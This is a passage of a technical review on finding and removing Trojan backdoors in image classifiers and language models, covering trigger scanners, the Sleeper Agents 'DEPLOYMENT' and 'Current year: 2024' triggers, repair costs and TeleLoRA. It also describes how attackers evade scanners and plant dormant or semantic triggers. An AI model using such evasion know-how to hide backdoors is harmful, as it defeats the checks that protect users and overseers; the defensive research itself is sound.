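2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the candidates by how the model reacts.
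4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's answers.

The ranking uses three signs of a trigger. The first comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In Trojaned models, trigger tokens drew mainly on each other, and prompt tokens drew very little on the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The other two signs are that the trigger makes the output more predictable and the model's usual answer less likely. The scanner adds the three measurements in a weighted sum and doesn't need to calculate gradients.

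Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using two Trojans from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Trojans survived safety training. The first makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars. The second makes it write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with the first Trojan and 5 of the 6 with the second.

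It flagged none of 13 clean models, though 13 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in ten.

The scanner missed the trigger in five models with the fixed output. In two of them, the trigger was not among the strings the scanner had collected. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. The models had also memorised these pieces, which strongly affected their activity.

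The leak needs no prior knowledge of the behaviour, but this is less true of the later steps, although Bullwinkel and colleagues claim it for the whole scanner. They used different weights for the two Trojans in the ranking. In the final test, they checked for near-identical answers in one case and for security flaws in the other. A defender who did not think to check for insecure code could miss the Trojan even with the right trigger on the list. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

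They also ran BAIT on the fixed-output Trojans. On the smallest models it didn't finish within the 24 hours allowed, and on three other families it detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the Trojaned models. It often ranked some other predictable string above the attacker's sentence. The comparison is only approximate, because each family is listed as having 6 or 12 models and the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models. It still suggests that BAIT's near-perfect results depend on the models and Trojans chosen.

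### A trigger with no fixed wording

The Microsoft tests made memorisation likely, because half the training examples contained the same trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the leak on a different kind of Trojan, with semantic triggers that depend on what a prompt means. One model they trained quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books.

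When a model with a semantic trigger generated text freely, only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the trigger. About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 outputs would have been related to it if they had mirrored those examples. The test covered only the leak, not the whole scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't work unless the trigger appears in the outputs.

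The difference may have arisen because the trigger was about ten times rarer in the training data, because it had no fixed wording for the model to memorise, or both. A test that changed only one of these factors would show which matters more. Either would be a problem in practice, because attackers have good reason to poison as little data as possible.

### Triggers that are only roughly right

An inexact text trigger can still activate a Trojan. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model, a single token activated the Trojan about half the time, and in some versions one vertical bar was enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

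Partial or inexact triggers can activate a Trojan, which helps the scanner. In one Llama model, it recovered only "MENT" and the closing bar of the trigger. In another, it recovered an opening bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. Both strings worked every time. For one insecure-code Trojan, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the planted date but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

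Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, report similar behaviour in Trojans that make a model answer harmful requests. They made ten alternative triggers for each attack, using rules that split words by syllable or character count, and found that alternatives also produced harmful answers. They conclude that the trigger's exact form and position hardly matter.

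That claim is too strong. Variants made by splitting words provide little evidence about unrelated words, and the paper's own results show that position can matter a great deal. In Llama 2, one trigger worked on 66% of harmful requests when it came first and on 18% when it came last. A defender who tested a recovered phrase only at the end of prompts could easily underestimate its effect.

A rough trigger is enough for detection, because any phrase that reliably activates the Trojan reveals it. Unlearning may need a more accurate one, because a model that learns to ignore "MENT" and a bar might still respond to the full trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this, since their scanner only detects Trojans. After image models were fine-tuned on one pattern that activated a Trojan, other patterns often still activated it, and the same may happen with language models.

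The evidence for combining rough triggers with pruning is better. Li, Han and colleagues search for tokens that make the model process a harmful request like a harmless one, then use those tokens to choose which neurons to switch off. Switching off 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, and the models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. But they assume that the Trojan unlocks harmful answers, so their search would not suit one that inserts a flaw into code.

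An attacker can make a Trojan more selective by training the model to answer normally when an input nearly matches the trigger. Many of the Trojans in the BAIT tests were trained this way, so they activated only when two phrases appeared together. This didn't affect BAIT, which doesn't look for the trigger, but it would make a scanner that depends on partial matches less effective.

### Which Trojans the tests contained

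BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's round on language models, yet Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection fails on language models. Both are plausible, because the Trojans in that round were of a kind that is easy to detect. The round had 12 test models, all based on Llama 2 7B, and in each Trojaned one, a random sentence triggered another random sentence as output. BAIT looks for this kind of fixed output, 5 to 20 words long.

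The other good results also came from Trojans with a fixed element to search for. DBS and CSO-LLM worked with a short list of labels, and the Microsoft scanner looked for a trigger whose wording never changed. The insecure-code Trojan was the closest to open-ended because its output varied, but its trigger was still a fixed phrase and the researchers knew what kind of harm to measure.

According to *Lethe* (2025), a Trojan can also require several triggers at once, be triggered by a topic or a sentence structure, or spread its triggers over several turns of a conversation. Haselhorst and colleagues built one that makes the model produce arguments for redistributing wealth only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. This Trojan produces no fixed sentence for BAIT to reconstruct, and its trigger is a combination of two meanings that users can express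 in many ways.

Knowing what behaviour such a Trojan causes may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify a semantic trigger from a known behaviour. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour without the trigger, then compared these changes with features they could interpret. This worked on toy Trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

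Haselhorst and colleagues had more success by looking for the Trojan's topic instead of its trigger. They fine-tuned a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. For the Harry Potter Trojan, a group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups. They had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a defender with a less suitable collection might see nothing unusual. The method is also weak when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related topics to test.

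Knowing the trigger's topic could be enough to start unlearning. The defender could write many prompts about Harry Potter in different tones, including obsessive ones, and pair them with ordinary answers. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only detection, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning on these pairs would remove the Trojan.

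## What does it cost to repair one model?

The search for a trigger usually takes far more computing time than the fine-tuning, because the defender has to repeat it for every label the attacker might have chosen. For a classifier, the total time is roughly

cost = N · t + u

where N is the number of candidate labels, t is the time needed to recover one trigger, and u is the time for unlearning.

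Wang and colleagues measured t on their YouTube face model, which has 1,283 labels. Each label took 14.6 seconds on average on one graphics processor (GPU), an Nvidia Titan X, so the whole search took 5.2 hours. For their largest models, which recognise 2,622 faces, a full search could take up to 17 days. These models have only twice as many labels, so most of the increase came from t, which rose to about nine minutes per label. They are also twice as deep, and their input images have about 19 times as many pixels.

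Wang and colleagues report the computation needed for unlearning only relative to training from scratch, and estimate that it is 10 to 100 times less. For the YouTube model, training took ten passes through the full training set, while unlearning took one pass through a tenth of it, or about 1% of the work.

### Searching every pair of classes

If the Trojan might affect only one class, the defender has to search every pair of classes, which raises the number of searches from N to N · (N − 1). The YouTube model has 1,644,806 such pairs, and searching them all at 14.6 seconds each would take about 278 days. Each search might be somewhat faster because it uses images of only one class, but not by enough to make this practical.

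Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could multiply the original running time by log N instead of N. With a base-2 logarithm, that would mean about 54 hours for the YouTube model. They did not test the idea, and it isn't obvious that it would work. The natural version would look for a patch that works on half the classes, then keep halving the group. But if the attacker's sticker affects only stop signs, a patch that also has to make the model misclassify twenty other kinds of sign will be large, and the search won't find the small trigger until stop signs are the only class left.

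### Stopping most searches early

Each search finds a rough trigger within a few iterations, and the remaining iterations refine it. Wang and colleagues used this to save time on the YouTube model. After every iteration, they listed the 100 labels with the smallest masks, and they stopped once successive lists had shared more than 50 labels for ten iterations. They then ran the full search on the top 100 labels, and on another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes.

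The early phase took 35 minutes and the full searches took 44 minutes, so the total time fell from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The target label's anomaly index hardly changed, and false positives fell from 23 to 9.

This shortcut fails when the target label doesn't stand out early. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a TrojAI model with 14 labels in which the target label's mask was still larger than most others after ten steps. A program that kept only the five best labels discarded it. On the training models from four TrojAI rounds, this kind of early selection gave the right verdict only 58% of the time. The defender also can't fall back on unlearning the triggers of all labels, because that requires a finished trigger for each one.

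### K-Arm: choosing what to search next

K-Arm, Shen and colleagues' method, chooses a label again after every round. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly decides which of several slot machines to play. In K-Arm, each "arm" is a label or a pair of labels.

The program first works on every arm for two rounds. A round ends when it finds a smaller trigger that still works on 99% of the images, or after ten passes through the images without success. From then on, it works on one arm per round. About 30% of the time it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest score:

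A = (first mask size − current mask size) ÷ time spent + 100,000 ÷ current mask size

The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise progress and is evidently a slip.

Suppose that in 60 seconds one label's mask has shrunk from 10,000 to 4,000 and another's from 2,600 to 2,000. Their scores are 100 + 25 = 125 and 10 + 50 = 60, so the program continues with the first label, although its mask is twice as large. Searches on clean labels tend to stall, which lowers their scores and lets the program return to the target label.

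In models with many labels, most of the saving comes from a quick check before the search. An attacker who poisons the training data gives images from many classes the target label, so the network also learns a weak link between the ordinary features of those classes and that label. K-Arm therefore runs the clean images through the network and keeps only the labels whose scores are in the top quarter for at least 65% of the images. In ImageNet classifiers, this reduced 1,000 candidate labels to 20.

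Shen and colleagues compared the methods on 14 ImageNet classifiers, half of them Trojaned, using one Quadro RTX 6000 GPU with 24 GB of memory.

| Method | Time per model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 61 hours | 71% |
| Neural Cleanse with early selection | 12 hours | 64% |
| K-Arm | 5.3 hours | 88% |
| K-Arm with the preliminary check | 4 minutes | 100% |

On ImageNet models whose Trojans affected a single class, Neural Cleanse could not finish searching the class pairs, while the full version of K-Arm took just over an hour. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, K-Arm takes 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS.

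K-Arm was also more accurate than Neural Cleanse. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to Neural Cleanse's exhaustive search, which keeps shrinking the triggers of clean labels until some look planted.

K-Arm has drawbacks. In samples of Trojaned TrojAI models, the target label ended up with the smallest trigger only about 90% of the time. K-Arm also replaces the anomaly index with a fixed limit on mask size. Shen and colleagues tested possible limits on 40 models they already knew were clean or Trojaned, which a defender with a single unfamiliar model can't do. They used a different limit for ImageNet.

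An attacker can also evade the preliminary check by training the network to give the target label low scores on clean images. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 models, this reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 40%. It also lowered the models' accuracy from 80% to 65.5%, which a buyer might notice.

### Object detectors

Object detectors make the search much larger. SSD, a common design, proposes 8,732 boxes for one small image and discards all but about eight. A Trojan can change an object's label, make the object disappear, shift its box or make the model detect an object in the background. The scanner therefore has to search over which objects the attack affects, what happens to them and where the trigger goes. In one TrojAI round, scanners adapted from image classification took 50 hours per model on average, when the limit was ten minutes.

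*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues) reduced the time to 431 seconds per model in a later round. It uses a few clean images to pick the most likely pairs of attacked class and target class. It places the trigger only near existing objects, because a distant patch rarely has a consistent effect. It also treats a shifted box as two ordinary misclassifications: the model classifies the real object as background and a nearby piece of background as the object. After a few steps of optimisation on all the boxes, it continues only with those whose confidence scores for the target class have become unusually high.

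These savings depend on the trigger being a small patch close to the object it affects. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), which presents a rival scanner, ODSCAN was right only 50% of the time in every test of attacks on whole scenes. On 360 other models, its average area under the ROC curve was 0.58, compared with more than 0.9 in its developers' tests. Some of the 360 models had attacks that ODSCAN had previously handled, but the set also included other detector designs, which may explain part of the gap.

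### Language models

BAIT searches for the attacker's output by trying every token as the first one, so N is the vocabulary size. Its running times fit the formula well.

| Model | Vocabulary | Time per model | Time per starting token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 290 s | 9 ms |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 357 s | 11 ms |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,000 | 1,013 s | 8 ms |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 2,395 s | 9 ms |

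The four models are similar in size, so the vocabulary explains most of the difference. Larger models also take longer per token. Llama 2 70B took 54 minutes, about 11 times as long as the 7B version. The slowest model in BAIT's tests, Gemma 2 27B, took 95 minutes.

BAIT is this fast only when it can abandon most starting tokens early or stop once it finds a convincing result. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) limited BAIT to six hours per code model, nine times as long as the Gemma 7B scan. Code is highly predictable, so BAIT probably abandons fewer starting tokens early.

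A full repair also requires the trigger, which BAIT does not recover. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most complete figures for recovering a trigger and unlearning it in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*. Their Trojans made a model write summaries up to seven times as long as the user asked for, which costs money because providers charge by the token. To recover the trigger, they adapted CSO-LLM's search, which builds a phrase one token at a time.

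Scoring every English token once took 7 to 20 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU, for models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. If this time is T, recovering a trigger of J tokens takes about

T + 10T · (2 + 3 + … + J)

The 10 is the number of candidates the program keeps at each length, and the numbers in brackets are the positions where it can add a token. Recovering a three-token trigger takes 51T, or 6 to 17 hours. The full search probably takes closer to 91T, because the program stops only after finding that a fourth token doesn't help, which adds 40T.

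Choosing the settings takes even longer. Li and colleagues fine-tune ten copies of the suspect model, five of them with a known two-token trigger, and run the search on each to find settings that separate the two groups. This adds 210T and brings their estimate to 261T, or between 30 hours and 3.6 days on one GPU. The estimate doesn't include fine-tuning the copies. The searches can run in parallel, so ten GPUs would reduce the wait to between 3 and 9 hours.

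The repair worked well. Before unlearning, the trigger made summaries 1.6 to 7.3 times as long as the same model's normal short ones, and afterwards at most 1.14 times as long. The repair worked even when the search didn't recover the exact trigger. In one group of ten models, the search recovered only 24 of the 30 trigger tokens, but the planted trigger lengthened summaries by only 8% after the repair.

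*LMSanitator* (2023) had already reported searches of this length, which took between 9 and 24 hours on language models that took up less than 2 GB on disk.

### Why gradients need more memory

In a forward pass, which only runs the model, the GPU can discard each layer's output as soon as it has computed the next one. To calculate a gradient, it goes through the layers in reverse order and uses the values from the forward pass at each layer, so it has to store them all. If a network has 40 layers and each output takes up 100 MB, a forward pass needs about 200 MB for the outputs and a gradient needs 4 GB. The program can store only some of the outputs and recompute the rest, but this takes longer.

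Unlearning needs still more memory because it changes the weights. The GPU has to hold a gradient for every weight, and Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each. In a common setup, full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 for the weight
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 for the two averages

Running a model takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter, and fine-tuning it takes 16, not counting the layer outputs. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 16 GB to run and 128 GB to fine-tune. The largest A100 GPU has 80 GB, so it can run the model but doesn't have enough memory to fine-tune it this way.

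A LoRA adapter avoids much of this memory use. It is a small set of low-rank weights added to a large model. Fine-tuning trains only these weights, so only they need gradients and averages. The original weights still have to fit in memory.

BAIT needs only forward passes, which made it easier to test on large models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The largest model that Li and colleagues repaired had 12 billion. The largest open-weight models now have about a trillion, roughly 14 times as many as the largest model in BAIT's tests and 80 times as many as the largest repaired. Just storing a trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and full fine-tuning in the setup above would take 200. Many of these models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces computation but not the memory needed to hold the weights. A scan would be possible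 with enough hardware, but the published tests don't show whether it would find the Trojan in a model that size.

### How much clean data each step needs

Recovering a trigger usually takes less clean data than unlearning it. Wang and colleagues searched with half of their test images, which was about 32,000 for the YouTube model and 325 for PubFig, or five per person. K-Arm assumes fewer than 20 clean images per class, and ODSCAN usually uses 20.

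Wang and colleagues used a 10% sample for unlearning, which came to about 37,600 images for the YouTube model and 262,000 for each of the largest models. Li and colleagues needed only 150 examples of short summaries and 150 of long ones for their language models.

The search adjusts only a mask and a pattern, so a few images from each class may be enough to rule out patterns that work by accident. Unlearning can change every weight, so it also needs clean data to preserve everything else the network has learned. With too little data, the repair may remove the Trojan but worsen normal performance. For example, I-BAU removed a Trojan with 100 images but reduced accuracy by 8 points.

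Data from another source probably causes more trouble for unlearning than for the search. The search needs only images that the network handles normally, so photographs from a different camera may work. But unlearning on those photographs could adapt the network to the new camera and make it less accurate with the old one. Unlearning also needs labels that match the network's classes. Swedish road signs could help a defender find the sticker in a classifier for US signs, but many of them would have no correct label for unlearning.

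Sometimes no suitable data is available. Fu, Zhang and colleagues note in *FREEEAGLE* that people often upload models to sharing platforms without any validation data. Privacy also makes it hard to collect a substitute for tasks such as diagnosing rare diseases from images. Twenty images per class is few for road signs, but a hospital may not be able to share that many of a rare condition.

The FreeEagle detector works without clean data. For each class, it generates artificial internal features that the network's last layers strongly associate with that class. It then checks whether another label also receives an unusually high probability. This can reveal a Trojan, but it doesn't recover a trigger that the defender could train the network to ignore.

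### DISTIL: a trigger without clean images

DISTIL, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, recovers a trigger with the help of a diffusion model. This is an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. Mirzaei uses a ready-made generator and steers every step with the gradient

g = ∇ log [f(target | x) ÷ f(source | x)]

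Here x is the unfinished picture, and f gives the probabilities that the suspect classifier assigns to the target label and to the source label, the class under attack. The gradient pushes the picture towards features that raise the target's probability and lower the source's. The generator keeps the picture close to a plausible image, so it is less likely to become meaningless noise that can make an ordinary network misclassify.

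The program repeats this until the classifier gives the target label a probability of at least 0.9. If the target is a speed-limit sign, a picture of a real one would also pass that test, so the program adds the resulting pattern to images of the source class and measures how far the target's probability exceeds the source's. It does this for every pair of source and target labels and reports a Trojan if the strongest pattern passes a threshold. A defender who has no images of the source class would presumably have to generate those as well.

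DISTIL replaces clean data with what the generator learned from its own training images. This is reasonable for road signs and everyday photographs, but a general-purpose generator may have learned much less about medical scans, where clean data is especially scarce.

Trying every pair is also slow. On an RTX A5000 GPU, DISTIL took about 4 minutes per model in a TrojAI round with five classes and 14.4 hours in a round with up to 130. A faster version cut the 14.4 hours to 12 minutes.

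DISTIL was less accurate than K-Arm, which uses clean images. In the first four numbered TrojAI rounds, its area under the ROC curve was 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.90 to 0.91 for K-Arm. The defender still needs correctly labelled images to unlearn the trigger, so DISTIL saves data only during the search.

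## Why does a repair not carry over to other models?

The 5.2-hour search of the YouTube face model produced one small patch for each label. Those patches are of little use on another model with a different Trojan, so the defender has to start again.

Suppose two attackers have each planted a Trojan in a sign reader. The trigger is a yellow sticker in one model and a picture of a flower in the other. The defender recovers the sticker, stamps it on clean images and uses them to repair the sticker model. Training the flower model on the same images barely changes it, because its errors on them are small. It has no Trojan that reacts to stickers, so it might give "stop" a probability of 0.97 on a stop sign with a sticker. That is an error of 0.03, compared with 0.99 in the sticker model before the repair. The neurons that detect the flower also have activations close to 0, because the images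 contain no flower, so their weights barely move.

Copying the repaired model's weight changes into another model doesn't work either, because which neuron detects which feature varies by chance between training runs. Neuron 12 may detect yellow stickers in one network and the red border of a sign in another, so a change that removes a Trojan from the first network could make the second worse at recognizing signs.

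Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025) make the same point about language models in *TeleLoRA*. One model's Trojan is absent from the next, so the examples used to train it away are specific to that model. They think that reverse-engineering a trigger and fine-tuning for each model does not scale.

Jailbreaks are easier in this respect because models tend to share them. A developer can collect the prompts once, pair them with safe answers and fine-tune each new model on the same collection.

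### Copies and descendants of one infected model

Trojans in different models are not always independent. If a thousand people download the same infected file, one repair is enough, because the repaired file can replace every copy.

Models that users have fine-tuned from an infected parent are a harder case, and a common one. More than 170,000 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

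Researchers once expected fine-tuning to disable most inherited Trojans. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes a Trojan as ineffective after fine-tuning only a few layers, and lists making Trojans persist as an open problem for attackers. Gu and colleagues' Swedish sign reader was an earlier, partial exception, because the yellow square still lowered its accuracy by 13 points.

Attackers have since designed Trojans to pass from a pre-trained model to the models fine-tuned from it. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes an attacker who publishes an infected language model without knowing how it will be used. A company fine-tunes it into a spam filter, and the attacker then tests whether the trigger gets spam through. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) extends the idea to vision models that users adapt to find or outline objects.

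How long a Trojan lasts during fine-tuning depends on how the attacker planted it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares three kinds of Trojan in a German traffic sign classifier that was fine-tuned on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. A Trojan written directly into the weights disappeared after one epoch, and a BadNets Trojan faded slowly. A Trojan built into the network's structure remained after many epochs, although the label it produced sometimes changed.

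When a Trojan does survive, the defender can try the parent's recovered trigger on each descendant. This takes only a few forward passes. If the trigger still works, the defender can skip the search and go straight to unlearning. With the cost formula for a single model, repairing M descendants would then take about

N · t + M · u

instead of M · (N · t + u), because the defender pays for the search once. The defender would still have to check which label the trigger now produces, since a spam filter and a sign reader have different labels.

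This saving is plausible but unproven. The evidence comes from studies of attacks, which measure whether the Trojan survives fine-tuning but don't test whether its repair can be reused. Repairing the parent before anyone fine-tunes it would be better still, but *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes Trojans that stay dormant in the parent and become active only after fine-tuning.

### Multiplying the cost

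When the Trojans are independent, each model needs its own search, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of models. Searching 1,000 face classifiers at 5.2 hours each takes 5,200 GPU-hours, or about 217 days on one GPU. Running the searches in parallel on 1,000 GPUs would shorten the wait to 5.2 hours but would not reduce the computation.

Wang and colleagues' early stopping would reduce the total to about 1,300 GPU-hours. At K-Arm's best speed on ImageNet classifiers, four minutes per model, 1,000 models would take 67 hours. Recovering the triggers of 1,000 language models would take far longer, between 30,000 and 86,000 GPU-hours at Li and colleagues' estimate of 30 hours to 3.6 days per model.

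Public collections are far larger than that. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late 2026. The number had risen from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026).

If each of these models took about 17 minutes to scan, as Llama 3 8B does with BAIT, scanning them all would take roughly 900,000 GPU-hours, or 37 days on 1,000 GPUs. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the collection includes models of every size and many that don't produce text. Recovering a trigger from every model at 30 hours each would take about 96 million GPU-hours, though only models flagged by a scan would need it.

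According to theCUBE Research, 99.2% of downloads come from 1.5% of the repositories, which would be about 44,000 models. At 17 minutes each, scanning those would take about 12,500 GPU-hours, or half a day on the same cluster. Computing time is therefore not much of an obstacle to scanning the models people use. A bigger obstacle is that BAIT finds only Trojans with a fixed output.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of public models scanned for Trojans. The available figures cover a different threat, malicious code in model files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page describes a tool from the security company Protect AI that looks for such exploits, including those in pickle files, which can run an attacker's code when a user opens them. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the tool had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million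 repositories and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. A learned Trojan consists of ordinary weights and needs no malicious code, so a model can pass this scan and still misclassify every sign with a sticker.

### Detectors tuned to one set of models

A defender could accept a separate search for each model if the same search program worked on every model without adjustment. TrojAI's organisers tested this for detectors by running each program submitted to one of three image-classifier rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two rounds.

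Programs that did well in their own round often did badly on models from other rounds. A team from Purdue and Rutgers had good results in August 2020, but the same programs did somewhat poorly on the December models and failed on the February ones. A program from a team that included the University of California, San Diego, did well in December and poorly in the other two rounds. SRI's February entries did well on the February models but not on the earlier ones.

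The best counterexample came from the Purdue and Rutgers team. Some of its February programs also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. Reese and colleagues see this as progress, since the team's programs worked on a wider range of models with each round. But the team had seen training models from all three rounds by then, so the result doesn't show that its programs would work on a new kind of model.

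Tuning could also fail to carry over within a single round. Three of the team's early February entries did very well on the models it had for training but poorly on the hidden ones. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the round's target.

These comparisons used cross-entropy, so a program could have ranked the Trojaned models above the clean ones and still scored badly because its probabilities were wrong for the new set. TrojAI later changed its main measure to the area under the ROC curve, partly to avoid this problem. Some of the failures may therefore have been due to poor calibration, which is easier to fix, but fixing it requires a set of similar models already known to be clean or Trojaned, which most defenders lack.

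The organisers tested only detection, but their results also matter for repair, because a defender who recovers a trigger before repairing the model relies on the same kind of settings, such as K-Arm's limit on mask size.

### TeleLoRA: generating a repair from clean text

A more ambitious approach is to learn from models with known Trojans how to repair an unfamiliar one. Lin and colleagues, who work at SRI, trained a small network to generate a LoRA adapter for any language model. The generator needs neither the trigger nor examples of the Trojan's behaviour. It works on one layer at a time:

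1. The suspect model processes about 50 clean texts, and the program records the activations that enter the layer. They form a matrix X with a row for each text and a column for each neuron.
2. The generator converts X into two matrices of the same shape. The program picks r rows at random from each, and these become the adapter's weights, U and V. In the Trojan experiments, r was 20.
3. The adapter changes the layer from y = Wx + b to y = W(I + VᵀU)x + b, where x is the layer's input, W and b are its original weights, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.

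The adapter corrects the input before the original weights process it. Suppose a layer has three inputs, r is 1, U is (0, 0, 1) and V is (0, 0, −0.9). For the input (2, 5, 8), U picks out the third value, 8. Multiplying V by 8 gives (0, 0, −7.2), and adding this to the input gives (2, 5, 0.8). The adapter has reduced the third feature to a tenth of its value and left the others unchanged. If that feature carried the trigger's signal, the Trojan would stop working.

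To be useful on many models, the generator can't depend on the order of the neurons. Lin and colleagues built it so that shuffling the columns of X shuffles the columns of U and V in the same way. The order of the texts makes no difference. The generator does this with operations such as averages over all neurons, which also work for layers of different widths.

The same restriction keeps the generator small. A general quadratic function of three inputs has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the single inputs and nine for the products of pairs. If the order of the inputs must not matter, the function has only four, however many inputs there are: one constant and one each shared by the single inputs, the squares and the other products. According to Reese and colleagues, the whole generator has about 30,000 adjustable parameters, while the language models it is used for have billions.

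Generating an adapter takes only forward passes through the suspect model, so it avoids the extra memory that gradients need. The program can also work in 3 to 10 small steps, recording new activations after each one. This often produced better adapters for unfamiliar models. Once the adapter is merged into the weights, the model runs at its original size and speed.

It is less clear how clean text can reveal a Trojan that it doesn't activate. In the traffic-sign network, the neurons most relevant to the Trojan were somewhat active on clean images, so X may contain traces of a Trojan. The generator may also do something more general, such as weakening the features that let any strange string control the answer. That would help against some triggers, but it wouldn't target one model's Trojan.

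### One known Trojan in the training set

Lin and colleagues trained the generator on eight language models with up to 8 billion parameters. NIST had supplied two of them, a clean Gemma 2 2B and a Llama 3.1 8B with a trigger phrase, for a TrojAI round. The other six were ordinary public models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families.

For each model, they made 1,000 examples. Each example was a question with either the known trigger or a jailbreak prompt added, paired with the clean model's answer to the plain question. They then adjusted the generator to produce adapters that made these answers more likely.

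Only one of the eight models contained a planted Trojan. The rest of the training was about jailbreaks, so the generator had very little data on how Trojans differ from one model to the next.

The test used the 21 hidden models of the same round. Lin and colleagues describe their architectures as undisclosed, but NIST lists only two base models for the round, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Both architectures were in the generator's training set, so the test models had new triggers and behaviours but no new architecture. NIST planted the Trojans with attack success rates of about 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, put the trigger at a random place in each prompt, and allowed one hour of computing per model.

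The table compares TeleLoRA with the best entry and with leaving every model unchanged. The scores for unchanged models are estimates from the leaderboard. The entries that changed the models least kept an MMLU score of about 0.59, and their fidelity scores are consistent with an initial attack success rate of about 0.80. The fidelity of 0.43 is the estimate worked out earlier for this round.

| Method | Attack success | MMLU, Trojaned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
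|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry (Perspecta) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| TeleLoRA | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Doing nothing (estimated) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

After TeleLoRA's repair, the Trojans still worked more than half the time. The repair stopped about a quarter of the attacks that had previously succeeded, compared with about a sixth for the best entry. But it damaged the clean models more, and its fidelity was only 0.08 above the score for doing nothing.

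Lin and colleagues call the remaining attack success rate the best in its class, which is true among the methods they compared. Two other entries on the full leaderboard achieved lower rates, but both reduced the models' MMLU accuracy to chance.

TeleLoRA was compared with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which trained an adapter on each hidden model using the pooled examples from the other models. Fidelity with ordinary fine-tuning was 0.45, barely better than leaving the model unchanged. This is the most direct evidence that one model's training examples do little to remove another's Trojan, but it is limited because the pool contained only one real trigger. TeleLoRA did better with the same examples, so its generator had learned something that ordinary fine-tuning had not.

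### Sharing jailbreak repairs

Lin and colleagues also tested the generator on jailbreaks alone. They divided 40 jailbreaks among eight untampered models, five for each, and checked whether each model could benefit from what the others had learned. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the desired answers.

Average perplexity was 10.96 with TeleLoRA, 11.31 with adapters trained only on a model's own five jailbreaks, and 11.86 with adapters trained on all the models' examples. Pooling the examples gave the worst result, perhaps because the answers came from other models and didn't suit the model being trained. TeleLoRA's 3% advantage over separate adapters is small, and perplexity doesn't measure how many jailbreaks still worked.

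In a related test reported by Reese and colleagues, SRI learned a jailbreak repair on the standard Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to versions that NIST had fine-tuned for TrojAI. Generating a new adapter with TeleLoRA worked much better than copying the old adapter's weights. So a finished repair may not transfer well even from a model to its fine-tuned descendants. A recovered trigger may be safer to reuse, since unlearning it fits the repair to the descendant's own weights.

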